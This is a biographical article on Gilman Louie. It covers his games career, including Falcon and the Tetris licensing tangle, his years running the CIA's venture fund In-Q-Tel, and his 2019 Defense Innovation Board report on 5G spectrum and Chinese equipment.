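# Gilman Louie: from video game publisher to In-Q-Tel and national security technology

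## Games: the Falcon simulator, Tetris and Spectrum HoloByte, 1981 to 1999

Gilman Louie, born in San Francisco in 1960, is an American game designer and publisher who became an investor on behalf of the US government and later an adviser to it. He worked in computer games through the 1980s and 1990s. In 1999 he became the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had just set up. After leaving it, he invested privately and sat on government panels, including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He had moved into venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for a share of ownership, in the hope that a few large successes pay for many failures. The intelligence community is the group of US government agencies, including the CIA, that collect and analyse intelligence. Louie's best-known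 game, a flight simulator for home computers, became an example of dual-use technology, which has both commercial and military or intelligence uses.

### Nexa, Spectrum HoloByte and Robert Maxwell

Louie started his first company, Nexa Corporation, in 1981 or 1982 (accounts differ), while he was a student at San Francisco State University, where he earned a degree in business administration in 1983. His parents paid for it, taking out a second mortgage on the family home according to Sega Retro's *Gilman Louie*. *Tetris and Its Connection to Asian American History* (Chan, 2023), a memoir of the author's time as a Nexa programmer, reprints a 1985 speech in which Louie described moving his parents into a corner of the house, behind boxes, and filling the kitchen, bedrooms, dining room and basement with forty computers and ten programmers. He asked his recruits to give up their unemployment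 cheques and work for a year without pay.

Nexa relied on contract work. Its first major client, and its most important connection, was the Japanese software house ASCII, then Microsoft's partner in Japan. ASCII's staff came across Nexa at a computer fair. Louie says they mistook it for a Japanese firm because everyone on the stand who was not Asian had gone to lunch, and that one of them, on a later visit to Nexa's house, explained that they liked such companies "because you're cheap". Nexa also wrote a football game for the publisher Epyx, and spreadsheets to bring in money. *Red Threads* (2021), the sociologist Alex Wade's study of the Maxwell family's part in the games industry, traces Louie's flight simulators to an approach from ASCII in 1982, which led to *F-16 Fighting Falcon*, a 1984 game for Japanese home computers.

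Jeff Sauter, Phil Adam and Mike Franklin founded Spectrum HoloByte, the publisher through which Louie became known, in Boulder, Colorado, in 1983. They had a hit with the submarine simulator *GATO* before Louie was involved with the company. Sega Retro also credits Louie with founding it, which is a common error.

Robert Maxwell, the British newspaper owner, brought Nexa and Spectrum HoloByte together. He had bought Mirror Group Newspapers in 1984 and with it a small software publisher, Mirrorsoft, whose head, Jim Mackonochie, was a former Royal Navy officer who liked military simulations. The group wanted a foothold in America. By the summer of 1986, Wade found, the Maxwells controlled both Nexa and Spectrum HoloByte, and Louie and Adam each kept a tenth of his own company. By 1987 a new holding company, Sphere, controlled both firms, and Maxwell held 89% of Sphere through Swico, a Liechtenstein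 company. Accounts of the merger give both 1986 and 1987, probably because Maxwell bought into the firms in the first year and had combined them by the second.

Chan recalls that the merger added only two people to Nexa's staff, one of them Adam, who served as president with Louie as chief executive. The programmers and much of the management of the company that traded as Spectrum HoloByte after 1987 therefore came from Nexa. Louie can fairly claim to have built the company, although he did not found it and did not control it until 1992.

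### Falcon and the Air Force trainers

*Falcon*, which Spectrum HoloByte published in 1987, simulated an F-16 fighter on an ordinary office computer. HistoryNet reports that enthusiasts regard the Falcon series as the pinnacle of F-16 study simulations, which reproduce one aircraft in depth rather than many in modest detail. The player had to work the aircraft's radar and weapons and read its head-up display, the glass plate in front of the pilot that shows flight and targeting data. Trainee pilots have to learn these procedures too.

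Keizer reported in *Fly and Fight*, in the March 1989 issue of the magazine *Compute!*, that Sphere had signed a seven-year agreement with Perceptronics, a defence contractor that had already sold tank and antitank-missile simulators to the military. Sphere was to supply the software and Perceptronics to build the machines, a planned family of seven F-16 trainers called the Avionics Situational Awareness Trainer. Each would drill students in particular parts of air combat, such as intercepting another aircraft or getting used to the head-up display, rather than serve as a full flight simulator. One to three personal computers with Intel's 80386 processor would drive each trainer's displays, and a network could link up to a dozen trainers so that students could fly in formation or fight one another.

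The trainer's attraction was its price of $165,000, about a third to two fifths of the $400,000 to $500,000 that competing trainers could cost. The saving came from nearly off-the-shelf computers and from software that the games market had, in effect, already paid Sphere to develop. Both figures came from Mike Adams, the project manager at Perceptronics, who had the cheaper machine to sell, and Keizer does not say whether the more expensive trainers did the same job. Keizer also describes only a plan and gives no count of machines ordered or delivered. His article is good evidence that a military supplier thought a consumer game was worth building on ("They really know how to drive an AT," Adams said, meaning IBM's office computer of the day), but it does not show what the Air Force eventually got out of the agreement.

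### The Tetris licence

Louie's official biographies credit him with licensing *Tetris* from its Soviet developers. Whether that is accurate depends on who sold which rights to whom and when.

Alexey Pajitnov created *Tetris* in 1984 at the Moscow Computer Center of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Seven shapes, each made of four squares, fall one at a time down the screen. The player turns them and fits them together, and completed rows disappear. Pajitnov could not sell the game himself because Soviet law gave the state a monopoly on trade in copyrighted works. He offered his rights to the Academy, and in 1986 his supervisor, Victor Brjabrin, sent a copy to a Hungarian publisher.

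Robert Stein, who owned Andromeda Software in London, saw the game in Hungary that June and wrote to Moscow for a licence. Pajitnov and Brjabrin replied that they were interested, unaware that a Western businessman might treat such a message as a contract. Stein relied on this reply to sell the European rights to Mirrorsoft and the American rights to Spectrum HoloByte for £3,000 plus a royalty of 7.5 to 15% on sales. Gary Carlston of the Californian publisher Broderbund had turned down the worldwide rights for $50,000 and later regretted it.

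Adam, not Louie, found *Tetris* for Spectrum HoloByte when he played it for two hours on a visit to Mirrorsoft. Accounts differ on how the company then got the rights. In some, Stein sold them to Spectrum HoloByte himself, while in *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 4*, from a serial history of the game, Mirrorsoft brokered the deal. The copyright notice on the box supports the view that the rights passed through London. Henk Rogers, in *My First Impressions of Tetris*, recalls looking for the notice at a trade show, where he was searching for games to publish in Japan. It listed Mirrorsoft and Andromeda as the copyright owners, with no Soviet body among them, and included the words "Licensed to Sphere".

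Louie's own contribution was to ask for new graphics and music before the American release. The game now had Russian parks and buildings behind the falling shapes and tunes from Russian folklore, and it was sold in a red box with Cyrillic lettering. Louie's company made the game's Soviet origin its selling point, which took some nerve in 1988. The co-founder of a rival publisher, Mastertronic, had declared that no Soviet product would ever work in the West. Chan remembers a simple game that his colleagues could turn out quickly, compared with the jet and space shuttle simulators that took up most of their time.

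Mirrorsoft released *Tetris* on 27 January 1988 and Spectrum HoloByte followed on 29 January, but Stein had no Soviet contract until 10 May. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 5*, a state trading agency called ELORG took over the negotiations from the researchers a few weeks after the release, and Stein closed a deal with it without telling his Western partners that he had been without a contract. Louie's company therefore sold the game for more than three months without a license from anyone with the authority to grant one. The histories reasonably blame Stein, though nothing in them suggests that either publisher asked to see his Soviet contract before shipping.

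The first complaints from Moscow were about the game's pictures. The title screen showed a small plane in front of St Basil's Cathedral, a joke about Mathias Rust, the young West German who had flown a Cessna through Soviet air defences to Red Square and was still in a Soviet prison. ELORG's negotiator did not find the joke funny, and Pajitnov disliked the scenes of the Red Army in battle. Spectrum HoloByte replaced both in a second edition.

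The grievance over money lasted longer. By the end of September 1988 the Soviet side had received nothing, although the American version sold more than 100,000 copies in a year. Royalties had to pass from Spectrum HoloByte to Mirrorsoft, then to Stein, then to ELORG, and it is still unclear where they were held up. Stein blamed the publishers. Within two years the game had sold 150,000 copies for $6 million. By 1995 the company claimed sales of over a million for all its *Tetris* games on personal computers, and said that nearly half the players were women.

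Louie's company also offered rights that it did not have. In May 1988 he and Adam agreed in principle to license *Tetris* to Rogers for Japanese home computers and for the Famicom, Nintendo's games console. Mirrorsoft had already traded the worldwide console rights to a subsidiary of Atari Games. *Falling Blocks*, a 2025 exhibition at the University of Toronto Mississauga, notes that ELORG had granted rights for computers only, so neither company had a console licence to give. Adam wanted to go to Moscow himself in early 1989 to find out what the situation was, but the London office told him that Maxwell's son Kevin would take care of everything. Rogers and Nintendo ultimately secured the console and handheld rights, the most valuable part of the business, directly from ELORG.

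Spectrum HoloByte eventually got a licence directly from the Soviets. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 8* dates it to 1990, after ELORG had cancelled Stein's contract for late payment, while *Falling Blocks* implies 1988. The later date fits the rest of the record better, since Stein was still dealing with ELORG under his original contract in February 1989. The exhibition's copy of the second edition also has Andromeda's copyright in the player's guide, although the curator suspects that the publisher was using up old stock. Pajitnov sold Spectrum HoloByte a sequel, *Welltris*, in 1989, and the company paid for his first trip to the United States in 1990.

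So the biographies are right about the company's position from 1990 and about the sequel, but wrong about the release that made *Tetris* famous. Louie's company got its licence for that release from London middlemen before the Soviet owners had signed anything.

### Independence and the MicroProse merger

Robert Maxwell died at sea off the Canary Islands on 5 November 1991. Investigators then found that he had run up more than $3 billion in debts and taken money from his employees' pension funds. Sphere came under suspicion because it was a Maxwell company with a business in California that looked profitable. In June 1992 British newspapers traced £14 million from the Maxwell group to an American holding company that Swico also owned, and the money seemed to have gone on to Sphere. Wade concludes that the suspicion was unfounded and arose only from Sphere's association with Maxwell.

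The same year, Louie and Adam arranged for the company to buy back the shares held by Maxwell's businesses, using money from Kleiner Perkins, one of the best-known venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. The deal was Louie's introduction to venture capital, as an entrepreneur raising money. The parent company then changed its name from Sphere to Spectrum HoloByte.

Louie's next deal was with MicroProse, an older and better-known publisher of military simulations. According to DOS Days' *MicroProse Software*, MicroProse's head, Bill Stealey, had advanced Louie's company $500,000 in December 1991, just after Maxwell's death. In May 1993 MicroProse was itself short of cash, and Stealey telephoned Louie to ask for help in return. Kleiner Perkins bought enough MicroProse stock to control the board and made Louie chief executive in June. The companies formally merged in December 1993, though Wade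 dates the merger to June, when control changed hands. From 1996 the combined company published all its games under the MicroProse name, dropping the Spectrum HoloByte brand that Louie had spent a decade building.

Spectrum HoloByte also bought the American arm of Rogers's company in 1993, and *Part 8* describes a business that had grown too far too quickly, with heavy debts and no reliable profit. Hasbro Interactive, the toy maker's software division, bought the business in 1998.

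### Falcon 4.0

By then the company had spent about five years on *Falcon 4.0*. The series had a history of being released before it was ready. *Falcon 3.0* came out in December 1991 with faults that drew many complaints, and COMPUTE! (1992) noted that patches appeared on electronic bulletin boards within days. *Falcon 4.0* was far more ambitious, especially in its campaign, a simulated war in Korea that would continue whether or not the player took part.

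Louie explained the design to Leonard Hjalmarson in *F4*, a December 1998 interview for a simulation website. The team simulated the ground war first, on the principle that armies win or lose wars and air forces support them. Louie gave the job to Kevin Klemmick, a programmer who disliked flight simulators and loved strategy games, which Louie thought made him suitable. Klemmick built a complete strategy game of armies, infrastructure and morale. To settle battles without simulating every shot, the team ran groups of aircraft against each other, such as F-16s against MiG-29s, and fed the statistical results back into the campaign. The team then simulated what an air force would do to support the ground forces and what the enemy would do in the air to stop it. The flying that the player saw was a layer on top of these simulations.

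The player's missions therefore depended on the state of the war, while most simulators of the time relied on scripts. In *Interview with Kevin Klemmick* (Bertolone, 2011), Klemmick explained that the program drew up a priority list of targets and then assembled a package of flights around it. Separate flights suppressed air defences, won control of the air, refuelled other aircraft and provided radar cover, all timed to work together as a real commander would plan them. All this had to run in roughly 5% of the processor's time.

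Varying the level of detail with distance made it feasible. Far from the player, the program stored a whole battalion as only a location, a formation and a list of working vehicles, which took a few bytes. As the player approached, the program split the battalion into separate vehicles and handed them to the flight simulation. Louie told Hjalmarson that a player could see this happen when a distant label jumped by a few pixels. The war also kept running while a mission loaded, so a player could hear an explosion during the loading screen and learn that the enemy had just destroyed his aircraft on the runway.

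Tanks in the game could drive through one another, because checking 100,000 vehicles for collisions would have overwhelmed a home computer. Nobody could test the game properly either, because a war took so long to play. To win, a player had to fly one successful mission for every hour of simulated time, and a typical war lasted twenty to forty days. A forty-day war therefore required 960 missions of about an hour each. Louie's team had "a couple of guys" play through an entire war and relied on statistical tests for the rest.

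Besides its complexity, the project had staffing and management problems. Klemmick, who warned that his memory was fuzzy after so many years, recalled that the whole team turned over twice and that for a short time he was its only programmer. Engineers worked in isolation, and three parts of the program ended up with three different coordinate systems. For the last nine months they worked twelve to sixteen hours a day. According to Key.Aero's *A History of Military Flight Simulation*, the project was nearly scrapped two or three times before Louie salvaged it. Klemmick likewise said that it had no strong management until Louie stepped in personally. Louie had headed the company throughout, so crediting him with the rescue also implies criticism of his earlier oversight.

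Hjalmarson's early preview, *Falcon 4.0*, gave the game's release date as the first quarter of 1998. It shipped that December, full of bugs. Klemmick would not call the release rushed, because he thought another year would still have left faults and MicroProse was "bleeding money". GameSpot's *Falcon 4.0 Review* found broken features but still recommended the game, partly because Louie had promised that the company would keep fixing it.

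According to the publisher, the military remained interested. Pete Bonanni, a serving F-16 pilot, worked on the game, and Louie told Hjalmarson that he did not like making a game without solid data and real pilots to check it. Tom Nichols, who directed marketing for the MicroProse brand, said in GameSpot's *Falcon 4.0's Maiden Voyage* that the Air Force had contacted the company some months earlier about simulations for training pilots. This claim, made by a marketing director in the week of the launch, is much weaker evidence than the agreement signed in 1989.

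Two more games were planned on the same foundations. One would put the player in a MiG-29, and the other, due about three months later, would feature the F-18 naval fighter in a war over Taiwan. In Louie's story, set four years ahead, China has built up a force of Su-27 fighters and a conflict breaks out over the island. Taiwan defends itself with F-16s, and the US Navy is heavily involved, perhaps with Australia beside it. The scenario made commercial sense because it gave F-18 pilots something to do, and it need not be read as a forecast.

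Neither game appeared. By late 2001 *Falcon 4.0* had sold 582,000 copies, but most were discounted to $19.99, and Klemmick suspected that MicroProse never made its money back. Hasbro shut down the *Falcon* team in Alameda, California, in December 1999. Someone then leaked the source code, and volunteers spent years repairing and extending the game. This delighted Klemmick, who said he would have liked to thank the leaker. Louie had become Hasbro Interactive's chief creative officer and general manager of its Games.com group, and he left for In-Q-Tel before the end of 1999.

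## Running the CIA's venture fund, 1999 to 2006

By 1998 senior CIA officials thought that commercial information technology had overtaken their own. In the 1950s and 1960s the agency had led the development of spy planes and satellites such as the U-2 and Corona. With the growth of the web, money and engineers went to Silicon Valley, where few people knew what the CIA needed. Many start-ups also did not want to sell to the agency, because a government contract usually meant following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of purchasing rules, and they thought the extra cost was not worth it. Meanwhile the agency was collecting more information than its systems could comfortably handle.

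### Who founded In-Q-Tel

*In-Q-Tel*, a 2000 account by Rick Yannuzzi published by the CIA, credits the idea for a new kind of company to Ruth David, who headed science and technology at the agency, and her deputy, Joanne Isham. Yannuzzi served on the team that set up the company. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, adopted the plan in May 1998 as part of a wider review of the agency's direction. A few officials then spent four months seeking reactions to it from investors, executives and members of Congress. They considered copying an existing body such as DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, but thought that none could keep up with the software market. They settled on an independent nonprofit that could invest in young companies. Smith (2014), a lawyer who helped design it, says it was modeled on the strategic investment groups at Intel, Motorola and Disney.

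Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, agreed to start the company at Tenet's request. He and a group of private citizens incorporated it in February 1999 as Peleus. They renamed it In-Q-It that summer, and it became In-Q-Tel in January 2000. The Q is a joking reference to the character who supplies James Bond's gadgets. When the trustees hired Louie on 21 September 1999, the company already had a five-year charter, a list of problems to work on and $22.5 million from the CIA.

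Louie therefore did not found In-Q-Tel in the ordinary sense, although Stanford's interview page, *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley*, calls him its founder. Yannuzzi calls Augustine the founder. AFCEA's *Intelligence Agency Seeds Technology Entrepreneurs*, an early article based on interviews with the company's leaders, describes Christopher Tucker, its chief strategic officer, as "one of the founders", so people evidently used the word loosely.

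Louie has a better claim to having made In-Q-Tel an investor in start-ups. Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), a thirty-member panel's review of the company for Congress, describes two false starts. In-Q-Tel first hired an established intelligence contractor to assemble off-the-shelf products, with disappointing results. It then wrote detailed requirements and invited bids, but SAIC, one of the CIA's traditional suppliers, won two of the projects, which did little to show that In-Q-Tel could reach new suppliers.

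On 29 September 1999, newspapers reported Louie's appointment and described In-Q-Tel as the CIA's venture capitalist. The panel attributes the coverage to a "chance interview", but In-Q-It (1999) issued a launch announcement through a public relations agency that day, quoting Louie and Tenet, so the publicity was at least partly planned. More than 250 small firms responded with ideas. They included the start-ups In-Q-Tel had been missing, which soon accounted for most of its projects. In-Q-Tel's founders had already given it the power to invest, and Louie built its investment business.

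The trustees had plenty of government experience, and included a former defence secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA. Louie had run start-ups and raised venture capital. Yannuzzi attributes his appeal to his Silicon Valley contacts and his reputation for building new companies, and does not mention *Falcon* or its military use. The CIA wanted a company "hip enough" to appeal to start-ups, as Government Executive's *Raising The Ante* (2002) put it, and a games executive suited that purpose better than a defence contractor would have.

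### From a list of problems to a working product

A five-year charter, signed in July 1999, set the general terms between the CIA and In-Q-Tel, and an annual contract supplied the money and described the year's work. The contracts were worth $28.7 million for the 1999 fiscal year, $37.3 million for 2000 and $33 million for 2001. The CIA kept the agreement outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation by adapting a form of contract that DARPA used. In-Q-Tel did not need the agency's approval for its deals, and companies could keep ownership of what they invented as long as the government had a licence to use it. Even that licence put off some software firms, so the CIA introduced a narrower one that covered only the agency's own use.

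The work began with a list of the agency's needs, which the CIA called the problem set. For the first list, staff canvassed more than eighty offices, interviewed about a hundred specialists and collected some 500 suggestions, which they reduced to thirty or forty and then cut again. Items had to be unclassified, because only a handful of In-Q-Tel's employees had security clearances, and they had to interest commercial buyers too. One item was a way for officers to browse the web unobserved. Others concerned searching large document collections and keeping out hackers, which banks also wanted. According to the 2001 panel, the CIA had apparently never before drawn up such a list for the whole agency.

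The In-Q-Tel Interface Center, a unit of thirteen CIA employees, compiled the list and linked the agency with In-Q-Tel. Its staff rewrote the agency's secret needs so that outsiders could read them. They also managed the contract and were supposed to find people inside the agency who would use what In-Q-Tel brought back.

In-Q-Tel then looked for companies through other venture firms, its office in Menlo Park, California, and a website where anyone could submit a business plan. It received about 600 plans a year, of which about ten led to funding, according to Molzahn's *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (2003). Staff originally examined the business before the technology, but reversed the order because a sound company was no use if its product did not meet a CIA need. Investments of more than $250,000 needed approval from the trustees or their finance committee. The interface centre could observe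 the internal review and comment, but had no veto.

In-Q-Tel's deals were built around a work programme, a contract under which it paid a company to adapt its product to the agency's needs and deliver something specific, such as a prototype. Only about half the deals also included an ownership stake, through shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Molzahn gives a usual range of $500,000 to $2.5 million, with a ceiling of $5 million over the whole relationship. In-Q-Tel did not invest without a work programme. By the end of March 2001 it had spent $30.1 million on programmes, pilots and related work and only $2.6 million on shares. On those figures it was mainly a buyer of development work, and the panel rejected the description of it as a private venture capital firm.

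In-Q-Tel then tested the product outside the agency, on unclassified data made to resemble the CIA's own. If it did well, the company, In-Q-Tel and the interface centre tried it inside the agency, first on a small scale and then with its intended users. To adopt the product, the CIA had to buy it under a separate contract. Before doing so, it compared the product with any rivals and gave it no preference for having come through In-Q-Tel.

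The CIA gained an early say in products that it could not have afforded to develop alone. By March 2001, In-Q-Tel had drawn in another $2.15 for every dollar it had put into shares and development. A product with commercial customers was also more likely to have a supplier still maintaining it years later. The companies got money, technical advice, a demanding test site and an endorsement. The founder of Oculis Labs, a later investment, told Coster (2013, *Venture capitalism for spy games*) that In-Q-Tel's backing "puts a little halo around the company". If In-Q-Tel made money on its shares, half the proceeds went to its own projects for the CIA and half to other technology work that the agency chose.

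### Slow adoption and the 2001 review

The last step, getting CIA managers to adopt the products, was the weakest. Yannuzzi had predicted in 2000 that it would be the hardest part, and that the venture would count as a failure if managers did not use the products. After a six-month review and more than a hundred interviews, the 2001 panel found that he was right to worry. Software for the CIA's classified network had to pass up to six review boards and 136 steps. Louie told AFCEA that the agency could not work properly if it took six to 24 months to absorb each new technology, when the technology might be out of date in six to 18 months.

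Many people in the CIA also had little idea what In-Q-Tel did. Analysts learned more about it from the press than from their own managers, and some offices resented its budget because they saw it as money taken from theirs. The interface centre spent more effort on overseeing In-Q-Tel than on introducing it to possible users. In one case staff found a user only after In-Q-Tel had invested, and the user did not want the product. The panel blamed the agency for most of these problems and noted that the agency had no clear technology strategy for In-Q-Tel to follow.

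The panel judged In-Q-Tel's model sensible, the risk to taxpayers worth taking and the progress impressive for a two-year-old company. In-Q-Tel had considered more than 750 proposals, contracted with 23 companies and started three pilots inside the CIA. One of its products was an electronic system for briefing the president-elect after the 2000 election. Briefers had previously worked from large binders of cut and pasted pages, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). A user of another product said it did in minutes what his technicians had told him would take two or three days. The panel advised In-Q-Tel to serve only the CIA until it had proved itself there. It also recommended agreeing on measures of success, because Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel each defined success differently.

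The panel's praise is somewhat credible because several members were investors who had begun as sceptics and could have seen In-Q-Tel as a competitor. But the CIA had chosen the organisation that ran the review, and one panel member, Howard Cox of the venture firm Greylock, was an In-Q-Tel trustee by late 2003. The panel also judged activity more than results, and could not tell from three pilots whether the CIA's intelligence had improved.

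Molzahn, who interviewed the interface centre's director in February 2002, reports that the agency responded by having the centre's staff consult users earlier and by paying for pilots from a separate fund. An office could then try a product without using its own budget. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did more to change attitudes. In a January 2002 article reposted by Information Security News, Louie said that colleagues at the CIA had stopped debating whether to adopt new tools: "Speed is everything now." In-Q-Tel received over 600 business plans between September and November 2001, about as many as in the whole previous year.

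Adoption was still slow. By late 2003 In-Q-Tel's companies had delivered more than 50 technologies to the CIA, of which 30 were in pilots and seven were in full use, according to Institutional Investor's *The Intelligence Investor*. Some failures are normal in venture investing, and many of these products were new. However, In-Q-Tel's count of "delivered" technologies is a poor measure of how many the CIA adopted.

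### Keyhole

In-Q-Tel's best-known investment from Louie's time was in Keyhole, a company in Mountain View, California, whose software was in use two weeks after the deal. Keyhole's program, EarthViewer, streamed satellite and aerial photographs over a network and let a user fly over a three-dimensional model of the earth, descending from space to street level. Its graphics grew out of flight simulators, a field Louie knew well. The customer was the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which supplied maps and satellite pictures to the armed forces and the intelligence community. NIMA had joined In-Q-Tel, through the CIA, in the summer of 2002, although In-Q-Tel's *Our milestones* gives the year as 2001.

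In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole in February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq. Institutional Investor puts the sum at about $2 million. In return, Keyhole licensed its software and helped finish a secure server to process incoming data for the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA). In-Q-Tel also worked with the company to make the software compatible with more government data. Rob Zitz, a NIMA director, said in the June announcement by In-Q-Tel (2003) that his staff had the program running in the Pentagon within two weeks and used it to support American troops in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and made its program the basis of Google Earth. In-Q-Tel received Google shares for its stake and later sold 5,636 of them.

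Keyhole was an atypical investment because In-Q-Tel did not have to wait for a prototype and had a customer outside the CIA with an urgent need. Fortune (2025) describes Keyhole as looking to build a tool for NIMA, but its EarthViewer software was already on sale to estate agents, insurers and television networks, and some networks used it in their coverage of the war. The evidence that the software helped the troops comes from NIMA and In-Q-Tel, which both had reason to advertise a success. Their claims are hard to check because in June 2015 the CIA refused a freedom of information request for its correspondence about Keyhole.

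### Results by 2006

When Louie left, In-Q-Tel's *Yoran to Lead Strategic Venture Fund for the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2006) claimed that the fund had worked with nearly 90 companies and delivered more than 100 "technology solutions", but did not state how many were in use. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had become a partner in 2004 and the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2005, which suggests that other agencies saw some value in working with In-Q-Tel.

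Several of the companies In-Q-Tel backed did well. ArnoldIT's *Government High-Tech Investments* (2008) lists the security software company ArcSight, which In-Q-Tel backed in 2002, and Systems Research and Development, which IBM later bought. The latter's software helped casinos spot dishonest employees by finding hidden links among names, addresses and phone records, and In-Q-Tel saw that it could serve national security too. In-Q-Tel was also one of the early backers of Palantir, whose software combines scattered records so that analysts can find patterns in them. Two decades later, in 2025, investors valued Palantir at $250 billion, according to Fortune. Fortune also lists the weapons maker Anduril among In-Q-Tel's early picks, but Anduril was founded in 2017, after Louie's time at the fund.

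Other parts of the government copied the idea. The army put $37.6 million into a fund in 2003, but without an equivalent of the interface centre. A. B. Krongard, the CIA's executive director, gave such imitations little chance. He thought In-Q-Tel worked only because information could flow both ways between it and the agency. Josh Lerner, a Harvard professor who studies venture investing, cautioned Institutional Investor that it was too soon to call even In-Q-Tel a success. Start-ups typically take seven to ten years to mature, he said, and Louie stayed at In-Q-Tel for a little over six.

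### Staff profits, secrecy and public money

In-Q-Tel's employees stood to gain personally from its investments. A compulsory scheme put part of their pay, 10% according to the Arizona Daily Star, into a fund that bought shares in the same companies as In-Q-Tel. The gains could be large. In 2005, In-Q-Tel received $12 million for investments that had cost it $1.96 million. The danger was that staff would favor companies that might make them rich over companies the CIA needed.

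In-Q-Tel defended its employee investment scheme by arguing that it had to compete for staff with technology companies, nearly all of which offered shares or options. The 2001 panel accepted this and described as safeguards the rules that trustees could not take part and that the fund could not raise or lower its share of a particular deal according to the expected profit. These rules stopped employees from putting their money only into the best deals, but employees still had an incentive to fill the whole portfolio with profitable companies. The requirement that each investment meet a need on the CIA's list limited the harm. In-Q-Tel ended the scheme around 2007, after Louie had left.

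Trustees had a different kind of conflict. They could recommend companies they had ties to if they disclosed the connection and did not vote on the investment. A 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation, reposted by Climateer Investing, described a trustee who joined the boards of In-Q-Tel and the software company Forterra in 2006, a year before In-Q-Tel invested in Forterra. Jeffrey Smith, by then In-Q-Tel's outside lawyer, replied that a useful board needs people who know the industry, and that the rules struck a balance. The Forterra deal came after Louie left, but any investor that recruits trustees for their connections faces this problem.

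The CIA's secrecy raised another objection. Jonathan Koppell of the Yale School of Management worried about Americans' civil liberties if a CIA-backed company dealt in technology that could help the government spy on them. Louie scoffed at the idea that the CIA might plant "trapdoors" in commercial software, since discovery would ruin both the companies and In-Q-Tel. Yannuzzi stressed that In-Q-Tel was not a front company, that it openly acknowledged its link to the CIA and that its tax filings were public.

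Those answers address hidden access to products, but offer little information about how an agency might use a product it had bought. In-Q-Tel could be open about its investments without the public learning how agencies used them. It would not discuss how the government had applied the casino software, for example. The company that made the software acknowledged having worked on Terrorism Information Awareness, a DARPA project that Congress stopped funding in 2003 over privacy concerns.

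Lewis Branscomb, a former chief scientist of IBM who had advised four presidents, questioned whether the government should own shares in private companies at all. He thought the government could give developers money, promise to use the technology if it worked, and then leave them to "sink or swim". Louie answered that a stake gave In-Q-Tel "a seat at the table" when a company made strategic decisions. In early 2003 Graviton, a company in San Diego, ran out of money and laid off its engineers when their system for detecting chemical and radiological exposure was two-thirds complete. In-Q-Tel helped move the technology to a new company, which hired the engineers.

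Graviton shows the value of staying involved with a company, though In-Q-Tel might have stayed involved through a contract alone. But Branscomb's alternative depended on a credible promise that the CIA would use a product that worked, and an agency with six review boards was in a poor position to make that promise.

### Louie's departure

Amit Yoran, a network security entrepreneur who had run the Department of Homeland Security's cyber security division, took over as chief executive on 3 January 2006. Louie stayed briefly to help with the transition, then left to start a venture capital firm in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yoran resigned that April. In-Q-Tel has since grown well beyond its size under Louie, with revenue of $108 million in 2024 and assets of just over $1 billion in 2022.

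## Advising the government on 5G, artificial intelligence and intelligence

Louie continued to advise the government after he left In-Q-Tel for private investing. In 2009 and 2010, a committee he chaired at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* in two parts. The committee thought forecasters relied too much on one-off studies by small groups of similar experts. It proposed a system that would run continuously, gather opinions from many countries and watch for early signs that a forecast was coming true. According to his official biography of March 2021, Louie also served on a technical advisory group to the Senate's intelligence committee and on a national commission on the intelligence agencies' research programmes.

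### The 5G report

The Defense Innovation Board is a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense on technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it until 2020. Louie served the board as an expert and special government employee from 2016 to 2020, according to his Milken Institute biography. In April 2019 the board published a study he wrote with Milo Medin, a Google vice president.

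Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks were then just starting up, and their speed depended mainly on how much radio spectrum a carrier could use. A 4G network could combine up to five channels of 20 megahertz (MHz) each, and a 5G network up to five of 100 MHz. In *The 5G Ecosystem*, Medin and Louie (2019) asked where the extra spectrum should come from. American carriers were looking mostly to millimetre waves, at frequencies above about 24 gigahertz (GHz), where plenty of spectrum was available. These waves carry a great deal of data, but only over short distances, and walls, leaves and the human body block them. Most other countries were building in the mid-band, around 3 and 4 GHz, where signals travel farther and get past obstacles more easily. American carriers could not readily do the same because the federal government, particularly the Pentagon, held much of that band.

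The case against millimetre waves rested largely on a preliminary study that Google did for the board. Google estimated the coverage carriers would get from putting 5G equipment on 72,735 existing towers and rooftops. Only 11.6% of Americans would get 100 megabits a second at the edge of a cell with millimetre waves at 28 GHz, compared with 57.4% with mid-band spectrum at 3.4 GHz, even though Google had allowed the millimetre-wave network more spectrum (425 MHz against 250). To reach 72% of the population with millimetre waves, carriers would need about 13 million base stations on utility poles, which would cost $400 billion. Verizon already owed about $120 billion and AT&T about $175 billion.

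Google had an interest in these numbers because it was developing one of the systems that manage shared spectrum. Bloom (2019), in *A post-Western wireless ecosystem*, thought readers should know that one author worked for Google and the other for a venture firm with ties to the intelligence community. But the estimate left out blocking by people and vehicles, and including it would have made millimetre waves look even worse. The research firm MoffettNathanson also found that after about six months, roughly 150 base stations in Verizon's Sacramento network could serve only 6% of homes in the areas it tested.

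Medin and Louie's larger worry was China. They argued that the country that leads a generation of mobile technology sets the standards for everyone else, as Europe had done with 2G, Japan with 3G and the United States with 4G. Three cases are limited evidence, but the market was clearly shifting toward China. Revenue at Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, grew from about $28 billion in 2009 to $107 billion in 2018, while its rivals Ericsson and Nokia shrank. Medin and Louie acknowledged that Chinese equipment was often better as well as cheaper.

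Banning Chinese equipment at home would not have protected American forces abroad, who would still depend on foreign networks full of Chinese parts. Suppliers usually help to run and repair the networks they sell, so their staff can install new software long after a security check. The evidence that Chinese companies were planting backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, was weaker. One of Medin and Louie's examples was a Nokia phone that sent data to a server in China because Nokia had accidentally installed software meant for Chinese customers. They conceded they could only speculate about whether such flaws were spread on purpose.

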